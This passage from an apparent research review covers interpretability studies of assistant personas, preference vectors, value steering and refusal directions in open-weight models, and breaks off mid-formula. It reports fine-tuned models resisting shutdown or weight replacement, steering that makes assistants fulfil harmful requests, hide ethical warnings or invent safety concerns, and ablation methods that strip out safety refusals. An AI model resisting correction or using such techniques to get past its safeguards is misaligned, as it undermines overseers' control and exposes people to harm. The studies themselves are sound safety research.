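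Even when given permission to, models playing a role acknowledged being an AI less often than they did without one, and the effect of permission varied between models. Size was a poor predictor of how often a model acknowledged it. Models of similar size differed substantially, and model identity explained more of the variation than parameter count did.

### Assistant features inside role-play

If a persona never mentions being an AI, its answers alone cannot show whether some of the assistant is still active. In August 2026, Danilov and colleagues looked for signs of the assistant among the SAE features of Gemma-3-4B and checked their main findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

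Danilov and colleagues collected 42,500 samples, each with a 50-token reply, in three settings. In the assistant setting, Gemma replied to users without being assigned a role. In the role-play setting, a one-line prompt cast it as Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or a dog called Poppy. In the story setting, a user asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion. The user messages in the first two settings were everyday remarks rewritten to express one of 25 emotions, because the researchers expected emotional exchanges to bring out differences between speakers.

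The researchers recorded which features were active at layers 9, 17 and 22 of Gemma's 34. They took readings at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I", where they expected to find information about the speaker. Thousands of features were active at each layer, so they dropped those that fired too rarely, those that fired about equally often for the assistant, all four personas and stories, and most of those that disappeared when they reworded the prompt (for example, from "You are" to "Respond as").

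Last, Danilov and colleagues steered with each remaining feature, in both directions, on 12 new prompts. A second language model compared the 72 steered answers with unsteered ones and described the most consistent change. They kept a feature only if it had a clear effect in at least two of the six combinations of setting and direction. This left 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. The judge's decisions about individual answers matched a human annotator's 92% of the time.

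Fifteen of these features brought out some part of the assistant. Six gave personas the assistant's habits, five made speakers describe themselves as an AI or something close to one, and four made the assistant take over from the persona or narrator. None of the 150 random directions that Danilov and colleagues tested had any of these effects.

Many of the habit and identity features were also active during role-play without steering. The table shows how often some of them fired:

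| What the feature brings out when added | Layer | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being an AI or language model | 9 | 95% | 74% | 77% | 99% | 47% | 21% |
| Comforting and validating the user | 17 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Asking whether there are questions | 17 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
| Reassuring the user that it is there to help | 17 | 85% | 8% | 29% | 69% | 14% | 0% |
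| Being Gemma, a model made by Google | 22 | 86% | 11% | 22% | 68% | 28% | 0% |
| Having or processing a task | 22 | 71% | 6% | 22% | 91% | 1% | 0% |

On average, the habit features fired in 82% of assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. In Llama, Danilov and colleagues found nine habit and identity features, which fired in 74% of assistant samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories.

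A comparison of all the filtered features gave a similar result. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. By this measure, the assistant and role-play settings shared 30, 44 and 24 features at the three Gemma layers, while the assistant and story settings shared only 1, 7 and 4. The personas became more distinct at later layers, where more features added a tone ("gritty", "childlike") or a subject ("dog", "heavy machinery"). The number of features the assistant shared with all four personas fell from 24 to 20 to 9.

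Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of assistant features and add an immersive state and traits of their own. They conclude that story characters lack this core. On this view, Gemma playing Jane is still partly the assistant, but a teacher in one of Gemma's stories is not.

### Bringing the assistant back

All four features that made the assistant take over were at layer 9. When Danilov and colleagues added one of them while Gemma played Lyra, an elven archivist, the model stopped speaking as Lyra and began to discuss how to analyse her personality. Because steering from the first token might only have disrupted the instruction to play a role, the researchers also steered in longer conversations, after the persona had already replied.

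Steering with three of the four features still returned the model to the assistant persona after a role was established. This worked only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message, which suggests that the model's way of speaking is partly determined while it reads that message. The experimenters caused this return, so it is not reassertion, in which the model recovers by itself.

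These features may have other functions when nobody is steering. One of them fired in every story sample but in no assistant or role-play sample. It may normally help Gemma plan a story, and strong steering may make the model write out the plan instead of the story.

### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues found that the assistant's style appeared when they subtracted certain features that make text more vivid and literary. They call the state linked to these features Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character instead of describing or presenting one. They found no feature that added only the assistant's way of speaking.

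Two layer-9 features in Gemma separate this state from ordinary assistant replies most clearly. The first, number 4360, fired in 8% of assistant samples, 91–100% of each persona's samples, and every requested story. It fired in only about 20% of samples in which Gemma continued someone else's story, so it seems to mark the start of a performance the user requested. The second, number 133, stayed active over long stretches of a character's speech. It fired in 4% of assistant samples, 45% of Jane's samples, at least 97% of samples for each of the other three personas, and every story, whether requested or continued. Jane was also the persona closest in style to the assistant.

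Steering with feature 133 changed how an answer was written more than who the speaker claimed to be. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted the feature during role-play, the elven archivist's answer dropped her velvet robe and scent of old parchment and began to sound like a chatbot's, but she kept her name and job: "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." When they added it in the assistant setting, Gemma wrote in a dreamy literary style but still began by calling itself "an AI, a complex network of code". These are single examples at strong settings, but they fit Maczan's finding that different parts of self-description can change separately.

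The researchers also tested eleven literary features, including these two, that brought out assistant-like behaviour when subtracted. They measured how far the features moved activations along a direction from the assistant to the personas, built much like the Assistant Axis but pointing the other way. Adding the features moved activations towards the personas, and subtracting them moved activations towards the assistant. At most later layers, the effect was larger than the researchers would expect from the features' alignment with that direction, based on a comparison with 40 randomly chosen SAE features.

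Feature 133 sometimes fired when nobody had asked for a role or a story. It fired most often when users expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16%), and playful messages also triggered it. When one user called the assistant a "wise digital oracle", Gemma replied with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles. Subtracting the feature restored an ordinary assistant reply. Danilov and colleagues suggest that this unprompted role-play may be one component of persona drift.

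A small pilot tested this in 24 conversations with Gemma and 24 with Llama, each lasting ten turns. Half were emotional and half neutral. Another model played the user and, in the emotional conversations, kept up the mood of the opening message. Gemma entered the mode on the first turn of the emotional conversations, and feature 133 stayed at about 72% of its usual role-play strength. In Llama, a similar feature was inactive on the first turn and reached the role-play level by the fourth. Neutral conversations barely activated either feature.

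In three of the emotional conversations with Llama, the model repeated safety refusals while the immersive feature was active. These conversations show that a model can still refuse in this state, but three are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### How much of a core is it?

The filtering makes the contrast between role-play and stories look sharper than it may be. The filter for uniform features calculated how evenly a feature fired across six categories: the assistant, the four personas and stories. Its measure, normalised entropy, equals 1 when a feature fires equally often in all six, and the researchers discarded any feature above 0.95. A feature that fired in every assistant and role-play sample but in no story would score

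ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.90

and pass. If it also fired in more than about 17% of stories, its score would exceed 0.95 and the filter would remove it. Any assistant feature that was nearly universal in role-play could therefore survive only if it was rare in stories. The feature for comforting the user, which fired almost every time in all five non-story categories, is such a case.

This cannot explain the whole difference. The filter would have kept features that fired for the assistant and in stories but seldom in role-play, and there were very few of these. Steering also suggests that the difference is real, because adding most of the habit features changed the behaviour of personas but not of story characters.

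The choice of settings may explain some of that difference, though. A role-played persona is talking to a user, while a story character usually is not. Habits like offering help or asking for questions need someone to address, so they may be missing from stories more because there is no conversation than because the assistant is absent. The user messages were also full of emotion, and a human teacher or a friendly janitor would comfort an upset person too, so it is unsurprising that the comforting feature fired for every persona that replied. A stronger test would compare a persona that comforts a user with a story character who comforts another character.

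The feature for being an AI fired slightly more often for the robot than for the assistant. It may represent any artificial speaker, in which case its activity in the robot would be weak evidence that the assistant remains. Its presence in Jamy and Jane, both human characters, is better evidence. How much of the assistant remains varies widely between personas. The comforting feature still fired for Poppy, but those for asking questions, offering help and having a task seldom did.

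A feature can also be active without affecting the answer. The feature for being an AI was active in 74% of Jamy's samples, yet in the sample replies Jamy talks like a friendly janitor and does not mention being a language model. Danilov and colleagues showed that adding features at about twice their peak activation changes behaviour, but this does not show that their normal, weaker activity does. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The researchers think that other features or tokens probably carried the same information. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that some of these features have little effect when active.

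The researchers created the personas by prompting rather than steering, which is the biggest limit on what their results show about persistence. Playing a role on request is part of the assistant's job, so it makes sense for some of the assistant to stay active during role-play. Steering may displace more of it. Lu and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B into denying that it was a language model, but nobody measured whether the features that Danilov and colleagues identified stayed active.

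The check on Llama-3.1-8B makes it less likely that the result is specific to Gemma or its SAE, but it used the same four personas, user messages and filters. Both models are also small. The results are evidence that, in these two models, prompted personas share more internal features with the default assistant than story characters do. They don't show whether those features control what a persona does, or whether personas share the assistant's preferences, which researchers have studied separately.

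### When training changes what "I" means

A fine-tuning study from October 2026 suggests that how a model describes itself can affect its choices, which makes self-description more important for safety. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B. Each version learned to identify with a different thing, either its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training dialogues contained only statements about what the model is and when it would cease to exist, and none that it should want to continue.

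Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or reject changes that would end one of these things. Averaging their results over the five models gives these rejection rates:

| Proposed change | Version that identifies with what would end | Average of the other four versions | Original models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete the old ones | 71% | 24% | 53% |
| End the running process | 62% | 7% | 29% |
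| Retire the model family | 82% | 58% | 39% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| Replace the preferences | 91% | 67% | 97% |

In every row, the version that identified with the thing under threat resisted more than the other versions did on average. The rates for individual models show no increase over the original models for goals and a small decrease for preferences, although the paper describes all five differences as increases. The original models' averages are also uncertain because gpt-oss-120b often declined to decide before the training.

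Another test suggests that the models were applying their new definitions and not just resisting change. Versions that identified with their weights agreed to be shut down in 74% of cases when an identical copy would replace them, but in only 18% when an unrelated model would. This makes sense if "I" refers to the weights, since they would continue to exist in the copy.

Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and the models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios. A more important limit here is that Hao and Ho fine-tuned the models instead of steering them, and fine-tuning can teach a model a whole set of connected statements about itself. Making a model say it is human for a few answers might also change which modifications it resists, but Hao and Ho did not test that.

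## Preferences under steering and across personas

When steering changes what a model chooses, the model may have lost the value that used to guide it, or it may still have the value and be acting on something else. In experiments so far, steering often changes choices, but there is little evidence that it erases the values behind them. The most detailed work is by Gilg and colleagues, who studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

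### From choices to a preference vector

The 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues scored included real chatbot requests, maths problems and harmful requests. Their scoring method assumes that a task's appeal varies somewhat from one comparison to the next. If task A has average appeal μ_A and spread σ_A, and task B has μ_B and σ_B, the model picks A with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

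where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the square root gives 84%. The fitted averages are called utilities.

The researchers then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict a task's utility from the residual stream x at the end of the user's message, before the model starts its answer:

predicted utility = w·x + b

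The weights w are the preference vector. On new tasks, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left an entire topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic remained at 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which mainly represents what a text is about, did worse in both cases.

To test whether the probe was tracking the model's preference for a task or only the type of task, Gilg and colleagues changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they told a model in a prompt that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose in line with the model's choices. In a more demanding test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that interest changed most in score in 36 of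 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

The vector may represent something broader than preference. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that a single axis represents both what a model treats as good and what it accepts as true. "Approval" might therefore be a more accurate name for what the probe measures.

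### The same scale in an evil persona

To see whether the vector tracks the preferences of the persona or those of the assistant, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics. For each request, they gave the model a ready-made reply that carried it out, and read the probe at the end of that reply. They did this with no persona prompt and again with a prompt that made the model Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. They also trained a text-only baseline on embeddings of the same conversations. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the score for harmless ones in Gemma:

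| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The baseline's gap shrank by about two-thirds, so the wording of the conversation can explain part of the change in the preference vector's scores, but not the reversal. A role prompt alone does not explain the reversal either, because a prompt for Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, reduced the gap without reversing it. The simplest interpretation is that the evil persona uses the assistant's scale for "better" and "worse" but places harmful tasks higher on it.

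This clean reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the ready-made reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil prompt moved the gap towards zero without reversing it.

Gilg and colleagues also measured the preferences of six prompted personas in Gemma: the evil one, Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. For all six, the assistant-trained probe predicted the persona's preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did, so the probe does not always track the assistant's preferences. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's and at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The second correlation is still weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. The first shows that, over the whole set of tasks, the evil persona's preferences were mostly unrelated to the assistant's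 rather than opposed to them.

These results fit Danilov and colleagues' finding that prompted personas share internal features with the assistant. The evidence is mixed for fine-tuned personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also beat the baseline for characters trained into the weights. In Qwen, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a sadistic persona and found almost no transfer in either direction, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. The two experiments used different models and training, so it is unclear whether larger models keep personas' preferences more separate or this fine-tuning created new preferences.

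### Steering the choice

To steer choices, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Across 150 pairs of tasks, this moved the probability that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. It worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both were harmless, lowering one task's score reliably made Gemma avoid it, but raising the score made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, probably because Gemma already rated ordinary tasks highly. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory.

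The same vector, trained only on the assistant's choices, also steered all six personas. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% to 95%. The evil persona chose harmless tasks when the researchers added the vector to those tasks. This suggests that the vector does not simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If it did, positive steering should always have pushed the evil persona towards harmful tasks.

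This kind of steering seems to change how the model rates a particular task without changing what it values in general. Similarly, if someone swaps the price tags in a shop, a customer who always buys the cheapest item will buy something different but still choose by price.

In a further experiment, Gilg and colleagues presented each pair of tasks to Gemma in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying worked only in layers above those where steering was most effective. Gemma may therefore evaluate the tasks while reading them, record a choice at the end of the message, and use it when answering. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

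This control did not carry over to Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering changed the probability of a choice by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering increased the effect only slightly. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, so predicting a preference well does not guarantee being able to steer it. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and this may make steering along a single direction less effective.

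### An evil persona and a refusing assistant

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma while it answered open-ended prompts, and had another model rate how evil the answers were. At the same steering strength, the results for the two personas were very different:

| Persona | Evilness, unsteered | Evilness, steered | Harmful requests fulfilled, unsteered | Harmful requests fulfilled, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
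| Evil | 3.14 | 4.9 | 0% | 95% |
| Default assistant | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0% | 45% |

The assistant scored at the bottom of the evilness scale at every strength tested, so the vector does not add evil regardless of persona. Gilg and colleagues conclude that it amplifies whichever persona is active, and they see the rise in harmful compliance as "downstream of the persona shift, not a separate effect".

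That last claim is hard to reconcile with the assistant's 45% compliance rate. The assistant began to fulfil harmful requests without becoming measurably more evil, and stronger steering raised that rate to 65%. A change of persona could explain why the evil persona complied more often than the assistant, but not why the assistant complied at all. The assistant may have rated the requests more favourably, as it did with steered tasks in the choice experiments.

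Other examples fit this explanation. With the vector subtracted, the assistant refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns about them. With it added, the assistant sometimes turned down work it considered beneath it, so steering in either direction can produce refusals.

The vector also affected whether Gemma warned users about ethical problems. The researchers wrote long prompts in which a routine business request hid a real problem, such as a tip about an unannounced acquisition. Steering only the passage that contained the problem suppressed the warning. In harmless versions of the prompts, steering the matching passage in the opposite direction made Gemma report nonexistent problems 49% of the time, versus 2% when they steered a neutral passage.

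Without steering, the evil persona prompt did not reliably displace the assistant. In one example, when asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered Gemma replied that it was a harmless AI assistant, declined to play a sadist, and talked about connection, growth and purpose. With steering, it answered in character and praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". The unsteered model kept its assistant identity even on a harmless question, despite a direct instruction to be someone else. This is not reassertion, because the model never took on the role in that answer.

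Such refusals also make it unclear how much of the rise in the average is amplification. The unsteered average of 3.14 may include refusals to play the part as well as answers in character. If so, some of the rise to 4.9 came from fewer refusals rather than a more evil character. However, the evil prompt did change which tasks Gemma picked, so the assistant may resist a role in open conversation but still follow it when choosing between two tasks.

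### Is there one agent behind the masks?

A vector that works across personas could suggest that a single agent is playing all of them. Marks and colleagues contrast two views of the model. In one, it is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, that plays the assistant only to further its own goals. In the other, it is more like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, which summarises their post, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

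If every persona were a mask over the same agent, probes trained on different personas might all be biased towards that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the default assistant was that agent. For all 30 ordered pairs of non-assistant personas, they trained a probe on one persona and applied it to the other. After they controlled for the second persona's actual preferences, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, but only at 0.29 with the assistant's. When they controlled for both personas' preferences, the predictions were most similar to the mathematician's preferences, followed by the assistant's, Aura's and the strategist's, which were close together. There was no sign that the predictions were biased towards the assistant's preferences more than towards any other character's.

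This counts against the idea that the default assistant is the real agent behind the other personas. It is much weaker evidence against a less familiar agent behind them all. Such an agent's preferences might concern things that none of the 6,000 tasks involve, or resemble none of the seven profiles in the comparison. If it played its roles well enough, these choices would also show little of its own preferences.

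The results support the idea that personas share some mechanisms. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that personas use largely the same circuits, with persona vectors adjusting how those circuits operate. A model with limited capacity can represent more characters this way than by building separate circuits for each. Both philosophers also worked on the preference study and cite it, so their paper interprets that evidence rather than testing it independently. Personas could also share a way of representing "better" and "worse" while disagreeing completely about what is better.

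A third possibility is that the assistant is a simulated character with some influence over the simulation. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas interprets one of Marks and colleagues' experiments this way, because the persona of Anthropic's model Claude seemed to push text towards outcomes it preferred even outside the assistant's turn. Nguyen's coin-flip results, in which many post-trained models predicted that the flip would favour the harmless task, also fit this idea. The preferences behind the text would then be the assistant's, not a hidden agent's. But if these preferences dominated everything the model wrote, they should have shown up more clearly in Gemma's other personas.

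### Do related values move together?

Steering towards one value may also change others. In psychology, Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges basic human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as caring for one's group and concern for all people, are neighbours, while conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, are on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors for 20 values follow this arrangement. With 20 values spaced evenly, two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

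cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites. They compared these predictions with the cosine similarities between vectors, after subtracting the average vector for all values. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, and how much each kind of vector increased the base model's choice of answers that reflect the intended value:

| How the vector was made | Match with the circle, base model | Match with the circle, post-trained model | Steering gain, base model |
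|---|---|---|---|
| From SAE features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
| Optimised to produce the desired answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| Optimised on pairs of better and worse answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |

All four kinds of vector steered the intended value about equally well, but only those taken from differences in activations matched the circle. An optimised vector can be any direction that produces the right answers, whether or not the model normally uses it to represent the value. Success at steering one value is therefore weak evidence that a vector captures how the model represents that value.

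Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. With vectors from activation differences, nearby values tended to rise and opposing values tended to fall. These changes are relative, because the researchers subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. An opposing value could still have increased, but by less than expected. The optimised vectors showed little of this pattern in Qwen3.5-9B and a slight tendency in the opposite direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

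This is moderate evidence that the models organise values somewhat as people do. Many arguments in the dataset express several values, and compatible values probably appear together more often, which could make their vectors similar. When the researchers used more examples with a single value, the match for difference-of-means vectors in the base Qwen model fell from 0.46 to 0.32, although about half of the examples still had several labels. A bigger limitation for the trained assistant is that the researchers tested the effects of steering on other values only in base models. The vectors matched the circle less well after post-training, so an assistant's values may not move together in the same way.

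Some of Schwartz's circular arrangement of values remains after post-training. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied ten of these values, mainly in post-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made one vector for each value from a model's ordinary answers and another from its answers when prompted to hold that value. In Qwen2.5-7B, the part shared by the two vectors reproduced the broad arrangement of the circle, but the difference between them did not.

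Most of the effect of the vectors from ordinary answers also came from the part they share with the prompted vectors. On an English questionnaire with a six-point scale, adding the vectors from ordinary answers to Qwen2.5-7B raised scores for the target values by 1.86 points. After Han and colleagues removed the shared part, the increase was only 0.23. This model therefore seems to use much of the same representation when it is told to hold a value as when nobody mentions the value.

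Models can also connect kinds of value that people keep apart. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of sentences that described good and bad acts. The correlation between grammar and morality ratings was 0.05 in humans but 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B gave a low grammar score to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. In several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, objects also seemed less valuable when they appeared near a harmful act. Steering a model's moral values could therefore have effects that a theory of human values would not predict.

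### Changing a choice without erasing a value

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to separate the two directly. The researchers steered ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, in six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Steering changed whether a model judged that a story involved a value and which of two actions it chose, but not whether it judged that an abstract passage was about the value. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors" that steering leaves in place.

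Zhang and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation. The models were nearly certain about most of the abstract passages, which makes those judgements hard to shift. The same change in log-odds that raises a probability from 50% to 88% would raise one of 0.1% only to 0.7%. They removed stories and decisions about which the models were already too certain, but kept such abstract passages. The difference may therefore come from the choice of test items rather than from any special stability of abstract values.

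When Gilg and colleagues ablated the preference vector at every token, Gemma still made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, even with ablation at the layer where steering worked best. So although adding the vector is enough to change a choice, Gemma does not need that direction to choose. Ablating random directions changed more choices, with only 75–96% staying the same. The researchers suggest that this disrupted other information Gemma was using. They also note that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to test whether a preference can be erased.

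Other directions in Gemma's activations also carried information about its preferences. After removing the preference vector from stored activations, the researchers trained a new probe on what remained. It predicted preferences on familiar kinds of tasks almost as well as the original probe, but did much worse on new topics. The new probe's direction also tracked the preferences of different personas nearly as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

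Cho and colleagues ran into a similar problem with moral value. Ordinary ablation did not reliably change the models' moral ratings, so they reversed the component along the moral direction r instead of removing it:

h ← h − 2(h·r)r

This did change the moral ratings, and also made the ratings of grammar and price more accurate. Cho and colleagues do not know why ordinary ablation failed, but suggest that the models may represent moral value strongly or in several places. If so, a model could keep a value after losing any single direction that represents it, and researchers would have to remove many directions together to test whether the value can be erased.

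## Removing refusal without removing the recognition of harm

Refusal seems much easier to remove than a preference. Gemma-3-27B made almost all the same choices after Gilg and colleagues ablated its preference vector, whereas many chat models stop refusing most harmful requests when a single direction is ablated. It is less clear whether these models no longer recognise harmful requests or still recognise them but no longer act on that recognition. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, but it comes from open-weight models, mostly with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and there is little direct evidence about what a model still recognises after the ablation.

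### The 2024 result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones at many places in the network, producing a candidate vector at each. They kept the vector that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, with the least effect on other behaviour.

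Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The direction may represent harmfulness as well as refusal, though, because the two sets of requests also differ in how harmful they are. Choosing the vector that best controls refusal does not remove information about harmfulness from it.

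Even in 2024, removing the refusal direction did not always end refusal. Arditi and colleagues also tested a permanent version of the ablation. Llama 2 7B then complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but with only 22.6% when the prompt was present. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models complied at similar rates with or without their system prompts, and the researchers doubt that the content of the prompts alone explains the difference between the model families. In some models, then, instructions can maintain much of the refusal after the direction is removed.

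### When one direction is not enough

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) compared single-direction ablation across newer models. On harmful requests not used to find the direction, the refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. No single direction worked in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers. One candidate direction reversed 4% of its refusals, another reversed none, and a third appeared to remove 88%, but only because the text had become incoherent.

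The figures for OLMo, Qwen and Llama come from a small edit to the weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the direction from OLMo's activations while the model ran, which is closer to the method of other experiments in this field, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way, while random directions changed none. The two kinds of ablation are mathematically equivalent when applied throughout a network, but here each affected only one part of it. The direction clearly matters to refusal in OLMo, but whether removing it ends refusal depends on the method.

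The same may be true of Llama. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026) that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They ablated it across more of the network than was edited in the September comparison, so the refusals that survived in that comparison may be due more to the limited edit than to a sturdier model.

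Wang and colleagues define the dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that controls it reliably. Each extra direction up to that number should make addition better at inducing the behaviour and ablation better at suppressing it, with little further change after that. By this standard, safety refusal had one dimension in both models. Even five directions did not capture the refusals that the models produced when instructed to refuse every request.

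A July 2026 study does suggest that safety refusal can need several directions. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated up to five directions in four Qwen 3 models and measured how often they then gave harmful help:

| Model | No ablation | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
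| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Ablating up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in the two largest models. In the smallest, random ablation raised compliance from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect in that model came from general disruption.

Model size probably does not fully explain why refusal takes up more dimensions in some models than in others. A single difference-of-means vector raised harmful compliance to 65% in Qwen2.5-7B but to only 7% in Qwen 3 8B, which is nearly the same size. In the 2024 experiments, removing one direction made a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model comply with 78% of harmful requests. The Qwen 3 models are newer and reason at length before answering, and either difference could matter more than the number of parameters.

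The extra directions may not all represent refusal. When Winninger added them to Qwen 3 8B on harmless requests, the second induced some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and the third and fourth had no clear effect. They would therefore fail the two-way test that Wang and colleagues use. Winninger also warns that refusal is hard to measure, because changing the judge's instructions can change the score.

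### Different kinds of refusal

The answer also depends on which refusals researchers count. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as declining a harmful request, asking for missing information and admitting an inability. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

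The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, whichever direction Joad and colleagues added, and the trade-off between the two was much the same. The choice of direction mainly affected the form of the refusal. For example, one direction might make a model cite its policies, while another might make it ask for clarification.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt the model should refuse because it could not know the answer, one it should refuse because answering would be unsafe, and a version of each that it should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at their most similar.

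The researchers also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. That is less impressive than it sounds. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the figure is always

√((1 + c) / 2)

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70, and would still give 0.71 if the directions were at right angles. A better sign of a common part is that a probe trained only on safety refusals could identify knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. The reverse worked much less well, at 58–63%, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then, later in the network, works out the grounds.

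So a single direction can control whether these models refuse without being the only one involved. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues had already found in 2025 that families of directions could each control refusal.

### How a refusal vector acts inside the network

Very different vectors could have the same effect if they act through the same parts of the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this in *What Drives Representation Steering* (April 2026) on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off.

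The attention part of each layer consists of several units called heads, and each head does two things. It decides how much to draw on each token so far, and it transforms the information that it carries over from those tokens. Leaving out normalisation, the output of a head at token i is

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (hⱼW)

where hⱼ is the residual stream at token j, W is the head's fixed transformation, and the weights aᵢⱼ say how much the head draws on each token. The weights add up to 1. If an experimenter adds αv to the stream at every token, and the weights stay the same, the output becomes

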